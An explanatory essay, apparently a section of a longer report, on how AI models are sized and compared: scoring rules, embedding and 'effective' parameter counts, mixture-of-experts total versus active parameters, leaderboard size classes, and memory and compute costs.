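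Strict pattern matching also takes almost no compute, always scores the same reply the same way, and can be inspected. A judge model can misread a reply, and a company can change a hosted model without changing its name, so a later run may not reproduce the scores.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues accept that following a format is an important ability but, like Yu and colleagues, want to keep it out of scores for other abilities. Berriche and colleagues found that none of the eight benchmarks they audited was meant to test format compliance, so on this view a strict format rule changes what those benchmarks measure.

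Many apparent format errors are also the tester's fault. GPT-5.4 never received the SecEval questions, and Qwen3.6 was cut off before it could answer those in RedSage-Bench. Falcon-3 7B gave the correct answer to the triangle problem in the required place but got no credit. Strict format scoring is hard to defend when the harness rejects replies that follow the instructions.

Requiring a format can also make the answers themselves worse, and a judge model cannot correct that afterwards. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used a prompt that allowed only the final line, with no reasoning before it, average accuracy fell from 73.6% to 43.1% on GSM8K but only from 62.0% to 59.4% on MMLU. On CoQA, a set of questions about passages, accuracy rose from 76.5% to 86.7% when the prompt asked for no format. Part of that gain may come from an easier task, because the model no longer had to quote the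 passage exactly.

Strict scoring is therefore better suited to tasks where following a format is part of the job than to tests of knowledge or mathematics. With strict scoring, the prompt should state the format precisely, and the harness should accept every reply that follows it.

Testers can serve both purposes by publishing the judged accuracy and the share of unreadable replies separately. For Llama-3 70B on MATH, the accuracy would be between 73% and 79% and the unreadable share 92.1%. The pattern score combines them into a single figure of at most about 6%, which could lead readers to think the model can barely do mathematics. Berriche and colleagues also recommend saving the raw replies, so that anyone who prefers a different rule can apply it without running the models again.

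## Gemma 7B: which parameters count towards a model's size

In February 2024 Google released two open models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B, and compared the larger one with Meta's Llama 2 7B and Mistral AI's Mistral 7B. Gemma 7B has 8.54 billion parameters, 18% more than Mistral 7B and 27% more than Llama 2 7B, although all three have "7B" in their names. Users accepted the scores but disputed whether the models belonged in the same size class.

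### Embedding tables and exact sizes

A language model stores a vector (a list of numbers) for every token in its vocabulary. These vectors form the rows of an embedding table, so

embedding parameters = vocabulary size × vector width.

Google's report *Gemma* (2024) lists a vocabulary of 256,128 tokens for both Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B. Gemma 7B has a width of 3,072, so its embedding table has 786,825,216 parameters. The rest of the model has 7,751,248,896, for a total of 8,538,074,112. Gemma 2B has a width of 2,048, so its embedding table has 524,550,144 parameters. The rest of that model has 1,981,884,416, for a total of 2.51 billion.

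For each input token, a language model looks up one row in a table of token vectors. To predict the next token, it multiplies its final vector by a row for every token in the vocabulary, which gives each token a score. Gemma uses the same table for both steps, while Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B each have two tables of 32,000 × 4,096. Hugging Face's *mistralai/Mistral-7B-v0.1* lists Mistral 7B's exact total as 7,241,732,096 parameters.

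The table below gives three parameter counts for each model, in billions. The last column leaves out an embedding table only if its sole use is looking up input tokens, so this count roughly indicates how much arithmetic the model does to generate each token.

| Model | All parameters | Without any embedding table | Without lookup-only tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 8.54 | 7.75 | 8.54 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.24 | 6.98 | 7.11 |
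| Llama 2 7B | 6.74 | 6.48 | 6.61 |

Gemma is the largest in every column. Its margin over Mistral is 18%, 11% or 20%, depending on the count.

### The objection and Google's reply

In the forum thread *7B or 8B?*, a user asked whether Gemma was a 7B model. A member of Google's team replied that many of the parameters were embeddings, which Google often leaves out of the counts in its papers and releases. The team member added that Gemma was meant for the same uses as other 7B models and was compatible with the same hardware and software.

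Another user correctly answered that 7.75 billion is still nearly 8 billion, and that Gemma's embedding table takes part in the computation because the model also uses it for output. Google's convention of leaving out embeddings fits Gemma 2B, which has 1.98 billion parameters without them, but by the same count the larger model would be called Gemma 8B. The convention also lowers the rivals' counts, so Gemma is still clearly larger than both.

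The hardware argument is stronger, though it depends on how many bits are used to store each parameter. At 16 bits, the weights need 17.1 GB for Gemma, 14.5 GB for Mistral and 13.5 GB for Llama 2. A graphics card sold as 16 GB holds about 17.2 billion bytes, so Gemma would leave almost no room for the text it is processing, while Mistral would leave 2.7 GB. At 4 bits, Gemma needs 4.3 GB and Mistral 3.6 GB, a difference that rarely matters.

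One user accused Google of choosing the name to make Gemma look smaller next to Mistral. Lambert (2024), in *Google ships it*, called the model "really 8B parameters" and thought Google wanted it compared with the 7B models everyone else was training. That size was popular because many people could afford to fine-tune a 7B model and almost anyone could run one. Google disclosed both parameter counts in its report.

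Meta named Llama 3 8B differently, counting the embedding tables in its size. The model has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, four times that of Llama 2, and Hugging Face's *Welcome Llama 3* attributes a good portion of the growth from 7B to 8B to the larger tables. The two tables, each with a width of 4,096, hold about 1.05 billion parameters. Without them, Llama 3 8B has about 7.0 billion, fewer than Gemma 7B.

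### How much of Gemma's lead could come from its size

Google's report gives these scores for the three models:

| Benchmark | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 18 benchmarks | 46.9 | 54.5 | 56.9 |
| MMLU | 45.3 | 62.5 | 64.3 |
| GSM8K | 14.6 | 35.4 | 46.4 |
| MATH | 2.5 | 12.7 | 24.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.8 | 26.2 | 32.3 |

Gemma leads Mistral by 2.4 points on average, but nearly four fifths of that comes from two mathematics and two programming benchmarks. On the other 14, its average lead is about 0.6 points. Hugging Face also tested the two models on six benchmarks and found a similar lead, 63.8 to 61.0, three quarters of which came from GSM8K. Gemma's MMLU lead in that test was 0.4 points, far less than the shift that reversed the ranking of LLaMA-7B and Falcon-7B when the scoring rule changed.

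Llama 2 gives a rough idea of how much scores rise with parameter count. Meta trained its 7B and 13B versions on the same number of tokens, and the larger one averages 5.5 points more on Google's 18 benchmarks. If equal percentage increases in size add equal numbers of points, 18% more parameters add about 1.4 points, which is over half of Gemma's lead over Mistral. The same calculation accounts for only 2 of the 10 points by which Gemma leads Llama 2 7B. This is a crude estimate from a single pair of models, but it suggests that the naming dispute matters for the comparison with Mistral and hardly affects the one with Llama 2.

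### What a class boundary does

Gemma 7B would qualify for a leaderboard class of models with fewer than 8 billion parameters only if the leaderboard left out embeddings, which brings its count to 7.75 billion. It would then rank first of the three models, with an average of 56.9. Otherwise, Mistral would rank first with 54.5.

Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard had a problem of this kind in October 2023, after it introduced size filters of 3 to 7 and 7 to 13 billion parameters. In *There's still problems with size filters*, spacecowgoesmoo pointed out that models labelled "7B" had 7.24, 7.11, 6.99 or 6.74 billion parameters, so the filters split the most popular group between two classes. Mistral 7B was grouped with the 13B models and Llama 2 7B with the 3B ones. Leaving out embeddings would have put both in the lower class, since Mistral 7B then has 6.98 billion parameters.

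The user suggested ranges such as 4 to 8 and 8 to 15 billion, with boundaries where few models lie, and Hugging Face changed its filters. Placing boundaries this way is sensible, but new models can land on either side of them. Four months later, the suggested ranges would have put Gemma 7B in the same class as Llama 2 13B, based on its total parameter count. It would have done well there too, scoring 56.9 against Llama 2 13B's 52.4.

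Another solution is to sort models by their names. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a survey of open models, includes Llama 2 7B in its 7–9B class, although the model has fewer than 7 billion parameters. This keeps models that are usually compared in the same class, but it lets developers choose their class by choosing a name. *Understand LLM sizes*, Nalpas's guide for web developers, compares size classes to weight classes in boxing and describes them as approximate groupings that emerged without an industry standard. The analogy is imperfect because boxing has an agreed way to weigh competitors.

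### Why the choice matters most for small models

Embeddings make up 9% of Gemma 7B's parameters and 21% of Gemma 2B's. The embedding table's share shrinks as a model grows because doubling the vector width doubles the table but roughly quadruples the matrices in each layer, and larger models usually have more layers.

Gemma's embedding table is larger because its vocabulary is multilingual. Google took the vocabulary from Gemini, which covers many languages, but trained Gemma mainly on English text. Many of the table's rows probably contribute little to scores on English benchmarks. A large vocabulary can still help by encoding the same text in fewer tokens.

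Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *PCMIND-2.1-KAIYUAN-2B Technical Report*, compare small models both with and without embeddings. They note that developers have no consensus on which count to put in a model's name. Their own model, Kaiyuan-2B, is larger or smaller than Hugging Face's SmolLM2-1.7B depending on the method:

| Parameters counted (billions) | Kaiyuan-2B | SmolLM2-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
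| All | 2.03 | 1.71 |
| Without any embedding table | 1.41 | 1.61 |
| Without lookup-only tables | 1.72 | 1.71 |

Kaiyuan averages 46.1 on mathematics, programming and Chinese, compared with 30.6 for SmolLM2, and 67.7 against 66.1 on general reasoning and knowledge. Kaiyuan is the larger of the two models when all parameters are counted, but the smaller when embeddings are excluded. Luo and colleagues write that their advantage looks more prominent without embeddings, which is true, but embeddings make up 31% of Kaiyuan, the largest share among the 14 models they list. Publishing both counts lets readers take that share into account.

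Papers also define "non-embedding" parameters differently. Luo and colleagues leave out both of Kaiyuan's embedding tables. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), a study of model architectures, subtracts only one table from a total that includes a separate output table. That formula gives Kaiyuan 1.72 billion non-embedding parameters and SmolLM2 1.61 billion, so Kaiyuan is again the larger model.

Total parameter count is the natural measure for questions about memory. For speed, it makes more sense to count only the parameters the task uses, though even this count is only a rough guide. *Granite Embedding Vision R2* (2026) compares two models that turn page images into vectors for search. They have almost the same total, 748 and 744 million parameters, but use only about 547 and 305 million to process each page. The rest are in vocabulary tables and, in one model, an audio encoder. The model that uses more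 parameters per page still processed 25% more pages per second, which the paper attributes to the way the software runs it.

### A "2B" model with 5.1 billion parameters

The size in a model's name can now be less than half its total parameter count. Google DeepMind lists Gemma 4 E2B, released in April 2026, as having "2.3B effective" parameters, or 5.1 billion with embeddings. The E in the name stands for "effective".

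Most of the difference comes from the model's 35 extra embedding tables, one per layer, each with 256 numbers for every token in the vocabulary. *Gemma 4* (2026), an article on the architecture, gives their dimensions as 262,144 × 256 × 35, which is 2.35 billion parameters. The model looks up only 8,960 of these for any one token. Leaving these tables out of a measure of computation is therefore easier to defend than leaving out Gemma 7B's embedding table, because Gemma 7B uses the whole table for every prediction.

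The effective count is still hard to reproduce. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), E2B has 1.87 billion parameters in its main layers, 0.40 billion in its ordinary embedding table and 0.46 billion in its image and audio encoders. Adding either the embedding table or the encoders to the main layers gives a total that rounds to 2.3 billion. For the next model, E4B, neither method gives the 4.5 billion that the report lists.

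The "2B" label also confused users. In the thread *Why is Gemma 4 2B same size as Gemma 3 12B?*, Google's staff explained that it describes computing efficiency, not storage. Google's documentation says that E2B needs about 11.4 GB of memory at 16 bits, including a 20% allowance for overhead. The technical report lists 4.6 GB for text use, which is what 2.3 billion parameters alone would need. The lower figure is presumably for a device that keeps the extra tables in slower storage. Hugging Face labels the model 5B, so E2B would fit in a class for models under 4 billion parameters by its effective count but not by that label.

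The choice of which parameters to count also affects Google's claims about efficiency. Google states in its technical report that E2B roughly matches the older Gemma 3 27B "with 10x less parameters". The older model has about 12 times as many parameters as E2B by E2B's effective count, but only about 5 times as many by its total count. E2B also used a reasoning mode in the comparison, while the older model did not. E2B leads 37.5 to 20.8 on competition mathematics and trails 60.0 to 67.6 on MMLU-Pro.

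### Equal size does not mean equal training

Mixture-of-experts models can also be measured by their active parameters. But two models of the same size, however their parameters are counted, may have been trained on very different amounts of text. Google trained Gemma 7B on 6 trillion tokens, while Meta trained Llama 2 7B on 2 trillion. Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens. Gemma 7B has 1.27 times as many parameters as Llama 2 7B and was trained on 3 times as many tokens, so its training took about 3.8 times as much computation.

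Lambert therefore argues for comparing models by parameters and training tokens together. This is often impossible because developers do not always publish their token counts. Lambert could give only a rumoured 8 trillion tokens for Mistral 7B. If the rumour is right, Mistral 7B was trained with more computation than Gemma 7B, despite being smaller.

More training can outweigh a large difference in size. Llama 3 8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, scored 13.4 on a later version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Falcon-40B, which has five times as many parameters but was trained on only 1 trillion tokens, scored 11.3. Interconnects' *Llama 3* finds that MMLU scores largely follow the number of training tokens multiplied by the number of parameters the model uses per token.

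Kaiyuan-2B allows a closer comparison, because Luo and colleagues adapted its architecture from Qwen3-1.7B. Both models have 1.41 billion parameters excluding embeddings. One is called 2B and the other 1.7B mainly because Kaiyuan stores separate input and output embedding tables, while Qwen3 uses one table for both. Qwen3-1.7B scores 61.5 on mathematics, programming and Chinese, 15 points more than Kaiyuan, and 73.1 on reasoning and knowledge, 5 points more. Luo and colleagues think Qwen3 probably scores higher because it was trained on more data, about 36 trillion tokens against 2.2 trillion for Kaiyuan. Data quality and training methods also differed, so the gap does not measure the effect of quantity alone.

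## Mixture-of-experts models: ranking by total or by active parameters

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and its total parameter count can be 30 times its active count. Classifying by total instead of active parameters can therefore move a model from a class of small models to a class of the largest. By comparison, leaving out the embedding table lowers Gemma 7B's parameter count by 9%.

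### How a router chooses experts

Each layer of a language model has a feed-forward part, which transforms the vector of each token separately and holds many of the parameters. In a dense model, this part is one network, and every token goes through it. A mixture-of-experts layer has several such networks, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. Raschka gives a simplified formula in an online explanation:

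output = sum of gᵢ(x) × Eᵢ(x) over the k experts with the highest scores.

Here x is the token's vector, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ(x) is the weight that the router gives it. Suppose a layer has four experts, k is 2, and the router's scores are 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. Only the first two experts process the token. The layer rescales their scores to 0.625 and 0.375, which add up to 1, and uses them to weight the two outputs when combining them.

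The next token may need those two, so all four have to stay in memory. This gives two simple estimates:

- memory for the weights = total parameters × bits per parameter / 8, in bytes;
- computation per token ≈ 2 × active parameters, in arithmetic operations.

The second estimate comes from *Inference economics of language models* (2025). Adding experts without changing k takes more memory but, according to *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), hardly any more computation.

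Researchers count active parameters in different ways. *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) includes the full embedding tables, and its smallest mixture has 108 million active parameters out of 297 million. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) counts only the weights of the experts that the router selects, which would give the same mixture about 16 million. The difference is proportionally smaller in large models, where embeddings make up a smaller share of the parameters.

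### Llama 4 Scout and its rivals

Llama 4 Scout has 17 billion active parameters and 109 billion in total. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it "by far the highest performing small model in its class", as Slashdot reported. In its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta reports that Scout beats Gemma 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Mistral 3.1. According to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, the Gemma and Mistral models in Meta's tests had 27 billion and 24 billion parameters respectively.

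The table applies the two estimates to these models and to two other Llama models. Memory is for the weights alone.

| Model | Total (billions) | Active (billions) | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | Operations per token (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 109 | 17 | 218 GB | 54.5 GB | 34 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 | 27 | 54 GB | 13.5 GB | 54 |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 24 | 24 | 48 GB | 12 GB | 48 |
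| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 | 70 | 140 GB | 35 GB | 140 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 | 17 | 800 GB | 200 GB | 34 |

Scout needs four times as much memory as Gemma 3 27B but 37% less computation per token. Meta points out that Scout fits on a single H100, a data-centre card that usually has 80 GB of memory, but this requires storing each parameter in 4 bits. At that precision, Scout takes up about as much memory as Gemma at 16 bits.

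By active parameters, Scout is smaller than both the Gemma and the Mistral model, and the dense models closest to it in size have 12 to 14 billion parameters. By total parameters, the closest models in 2025 were Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, a mixture-of-experts model with 140 billion parameters.

Meta switches between total and active parameter counts when describing its models. It calls Scout "our smaller model" in comparison with Maverick, which is true only by total parameters, since both have 17 billion active parameters. But Scout is smaller than Gemma 3 27B only by active parameters.

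Meta's claim is reasonable for a company that serves many users at once and pays mostly for computation. It makes little sense for someone with a 24 GB graphics card, which can hold Gemma 3 27B at 4 bits but less than half of Scout at the same precision.

### EngGPT2 in five groups of rivals

An evaluation might be fairer if it chose comparison models by both total and active parameters. Sassella, Chizzola and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian & International Open-source LLMs*. EngGPT2, a mixture-of-experts model from the Italian company Engineering Ingegneria Informatica, has 16 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. The researchers plotted popular open models by both counts, which separated the dense models from a cluster of mixture-of-experts models, and picked popular, representative models from both groups. They also included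 four Italian models and OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, whose size is not public.

EngGPT2 averaged 65.9% over eight benchmarks and ranked seventh of the 16 models. The first four rows below follow the paper's groups, except that the third omits GPT-5 nano. The last row contains the models the paper lists as trained to reason before answering. Average scores are in brackets.

| Group | EngGPT2's place | Models ahead | Models behind |
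|---|---|---|---|
| Italian models | 1st of 5 | none | LLaMAntino-3 8B (49.0), Velvet 14B (43.0), FastwebMIIA 7B (39.0), Minerva 7B (21.0) |
| Mixtures | 2nd of 4 | gpt-oss-20b (80.0) | Moonlight 16B (56.0), DeepSeek-MoE 16B (36.0) |
| Larger dense models | 4th of 5 | Qwen3-8B (83.0), Gemma 3 12B (73.0), Ministral 3 8B (71.0) | Llama 3.1 8B (61.0) |
| Smaller dense models | 2nd of 4 | Qwen3-4B (82.0) | Gemma 3 4B (61.0), Llama 3.2 3B (55.0) |
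| Reasoning models | 5th of 5 | GPT-5 nano (86.0), Qwen3-8B (83.0), Qwen3-4B (82.0), gpt-oss-20b (80.0) | none |

EngGPT2 can therefore rank first or last, depending on which models it is compared with. But the choice between total and active parameters makes little difference to its rank. It is second of three when grouped with the dense models closest to its total size (12 and 14 billion parameters), and second of four when grouped with those closest to its active size (3 and 4 billion).

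Qwen3-4B beats EngGPT2 on all eight benchmarks. At 16 bits per parameter, Qwen3-4B needs 8 GB of memory and EngGPT2 needs 32 GB. EngGPT2's only size-related advantage is using about a quarter less computation per token.

Moonlight has nearly the same total and active parameter counts as EngGPT2, although one table in the paper gives Moonlight's total as 12 billion instead of 16. Sassella and colleagues suggest that EngGPT2's better results mean it uses its parameters more effectively. But about four fifths of its lead comes from AIME mathematics and tool calling, and the paper lists Moonlight as trained neither to reason nor to call tools, so the difference in training could explain much of the lead.

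EngGPT2's rank relative to the models closest to it is also uncertain. Its average has a standard error of 3.6 points, so chance could explain its gaps of about 5 points to Ministral 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. As in earlier cases, format problems also affected the scores. gpt-oss-20b got no credit for any task that required several tool calls at once, because of a known problem with its output format. Its lead over EngGPT2 would probably be larger without that problem.

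### Three current models classed both ways

Artificial Analysis groups open models by total parameters. *Comparisons of Medium Open Source AI Models (40B-150B)* covers one class, and *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* covers all larger models. Both pages also plot scores against active parameters, as does its general overview, *Comparison of Open Source Models*.

The table shows three models from these pages, classified by total and by active parameters with the same size boundaries. The scores are from the company's Progress Index, which combines its evaluations into one estimate of ability.

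| Model | Total (billions) | Active (billions) | Score | Class by total | Class by active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2,800 | 104 | 341 | over 150 | 40–150 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 180 | 6 | 320 | over 150 | under 40 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 (dense) | 128 | 128 | 257 | 40–150 | 40–150 |

Mistral Medium 3.5 is the only dense model among the 12 listed in the middle class. The others use between 3 and 12 billion parameters per token. When models are classed by total parameters, Mistral Medium 3.5 trails the leader of its class by 27 points. It would be in the same class as Kimi K3.1 Pro if models were classed by active parameters, and would trail it by 84 points. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is seventh on the list for the top class, but would be third among the listed models with fewer than 40 billion active parameters.

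Both classifications separate Mistral Medium 3.5 from Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which is unhelpful because a buyer might well compare them. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next needs about 40% more memory but only a twentieth of the computation per token, and it scores 63 points higher.

*MoE Model Sparsity*, a set of interactive charts, shows that mixture-of-experts models are activating a smaller share of their total parameters over time. Scout activates 16%, Kimi K3.1 Pro 3.7% and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next 3.3%.

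### When the larger model does worse

The choice between total and active parameters also affects research on whether larger models are better. In *On the Limits of Scale* (October 2026), Saxena, Suglia and colleagues compared 19 models from four families, all of which take both images and text. They looked for types of question on which a smaller model beat a larger one from the same family. Each type had to have at least 20 questions, and the smaller model had to get at least five more of them right.

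Ranking the models by total parameters produced 375 cases. The researchers then repeated the count under stricter conditions. The table also shows each count as a share of all eligible comparisons. The share in the dense-only row is calculated from the paper's other figures.

| Pairs compared | Cases | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, ordered by total parameters | 375 | 3.6% |
| Larger model has at least twice the total parameters | 326 | 3.3% |
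| Larger model has at least twice the active parameters | 239 | 2.9% |
| Dense models only | 193 | 3.5% |

The third row has 136 fewer cases than the first because it excludes ten pairs of models. In seven of these pairs, the model with more total parameters has fewer active ones. The excluded pairs produced cases in about 6% of comparisons, twice the rate of the remaining pairs. So some apparent failures of larger models occur because the model counted as larger does less computation per token.

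The study's most lopsided case came from BLINK's jigsaw questions, where the dense Qwen3-VL 4B scored 84.0% and a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion total and 3 billion active parameters scored 60.0%. Ranked by active parameters, the larger model won. But the 4B model also beat a dense model with 32 billion parameters by 22 points on the same questions, and neither way of counting parameters explains that.

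The dense-only row confirms that larger models sometimes perform worse. Saxena and colleagues warn that models within a family can also differ in training data and image processing, so the study does not isolate the effect of size.

### Can one number replace two?

A single effective size would avoid the choice between total and active parameters. One popular rule of thumb estimates the size of an equally capable dense model as the geometric mean,

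effective size = √(total × active).

For Scout, this gives √(109 × 17), or 43 billion. A Hacker News commenter, coder543, called the rule years old and no longer relevant, though still widely quoted, but cited no evidence. The rule is hard to test on released models, and the EngGPT2 results cannot settle whether it still holds. The rule gives EngGPT2 an effective size of 6.9 billion parameters, but the dense models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in that evaluation have average scores from 21% to 83%.

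Experiments that hold the training data fixed are more informative. In *Unifying Mixture of Experts and Multi-Head Latent Attention for Efficient Language Models*, Mehta, Dandekar and colleagues (2025) trained small models on children's stories and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Replacing the dense feed-forward networks with experts lowered perplexity by 5% at equal total parameters and by 14% at equal computation. The mixture thus beat a dense model of the same total size. This contradicts the geometric-mean rule, under which a mixture's equivalent dense size never exceeds its total parameters.

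*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports the opposite result at equal total size. A dense model with the same 85 million total parameters beat every mixture tested, although the mixture eventually overtook a dense model that used the same computation. The dense model of equal total size used about 93 times as much feed-forward computation per token, whereas the mixture of Mehta and colleagues activated more than half of its parameters. Both studies used tiny models, so their results may not apply to a model of Scout's size. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) used models with up to 5 billion parameters and concluded that mixtures can make better use of memory than dense models. How a mixture compares with a dense model therefore seems to depend on the mixture's design and how long it trains.

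In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) define efficiency leverage as the computational advantage of a mixture-of-experts model over a dense equivalent. They trained more than 300 models to measure how it varies with the share of active experts and with the experts' size. Measuring the advantage this way is better founded than assuming a fixed rule, but a leaderboard could not easily apply the method to models trained on different data.

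The better parameter count for ranking also depends on the ability being tested. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tests models on obscure facts, which they have to store because they cannot work them out. Across 41 mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in scores, while active parameters explained 41%. This makes sense if the facts are spread over all the experts.

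Size is a weaker guide to reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, total parameters explained only 52% of the variation among 30 open models, and scores at a given size rose by about 2 points a month. A year between two releases could therefore matter more than a large difference in size. On SimpleQA, a test of facts, scores at a given size rose by only 0.03 points a month.

Scout was an outlier in Li's study. Its score matched that of a model with about 18 billion parameters, which is close to Scout's active parameter count. Li suspects that Scout often refused to answer, and the test counted refusals as wrong, so the match with its active count is probably a coincidence.

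Epoch AI proposes an effective size that reflects the cost of running a model, not its ability. When a server reads a long prompt, it processes many tokens at once, and the cost depends on the number of active parameters. When it has to generate short texts quickly, a model with four times as many total parameters as active ones costs about as much to run as a dense model with 65% of its total parameters. At a ratio of eight, the figure is 50%. Scout's ratio is 6.4, so its figure falls between 50% and 65%.

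| What is being compared | Scout's equivalent dense size (billions) |
|---|---|
| Computation per token | 17 |
| Recall of obscure facts, as estimated by Li | 18 |
| General ability, by the geometric mean | 43 |
| Cost of fast writing, by Epoch AI's rule | 55–70 |
| Memory | 109 |

The number of users affects the cost as well. If each token uses one of s experts, a server that processes b tokens together reads on average this share of the experts from memory:

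1 − (1 − 1/s)ᵇ.

If the router uses all 16 experts equally, the model reads on average 6% of them for one token, 64% for a batch of 16 tokens and 98% for a batch of 64. A person running a mixture-of-experts model alone therefore benefits from its low active parameter count at every step. A busy server reads nearly all the experts, but shares that work among many users.

### Precision and length of reasoning

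Size classes ignore precision, which affects how much memory a model needs. Mistral Medium 3.5 needs 256 GB at 16 bits but 64 GB at 4 bits, a little more than Gemma 3 27B needs at 16 bits. A leaderboard that classes models by memory should therefore fix the precision and score models at that precision, because compression can lower accuracy.

Classes also ignore how much a model writes. The computation for a reply is roughly

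2 × active parameters × tokens written,

plus the cost of reading the prompt. Before its training to be concise, Qwen3-8B wrote about 4,900 tokens per MATH-500 problem, which takes about 78 trillion operations. If Scout solved the same problem in 300 tokens, it would need about 10 trillion, although it has twice as many active parameters and 13 times as many in total.

Reasoning also changes the ranking. In Artificial Analysis's middle size class, Qwen3.5 122B A10B scores 261 with reasoning, above Mistral Medium 3.5 at 257, and 250 without reasoning, below it. The two Qwen entries have the same model size but different costs per answer.

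A model's price per token is hard to predict from its size. Artificial Analysis lists GLM-5.3, with 753 billion total and 40 billion active parameters, at five times the price of MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which is slightly larger by both counts. Competition and the efficiency of the software that runs a model probably contribute to such differences.

People who run models on their own hardware should first check which ones fit in memory at the precision they plan to use. Those who pay a provider should compare the cost of completing the benchmark, which depends partly on the length of the answers. A leaderboard could serve both groups by listing total parameters, active parameters, precision and average tokens per answer beside each score, and letting readers filter by whichever limits them.
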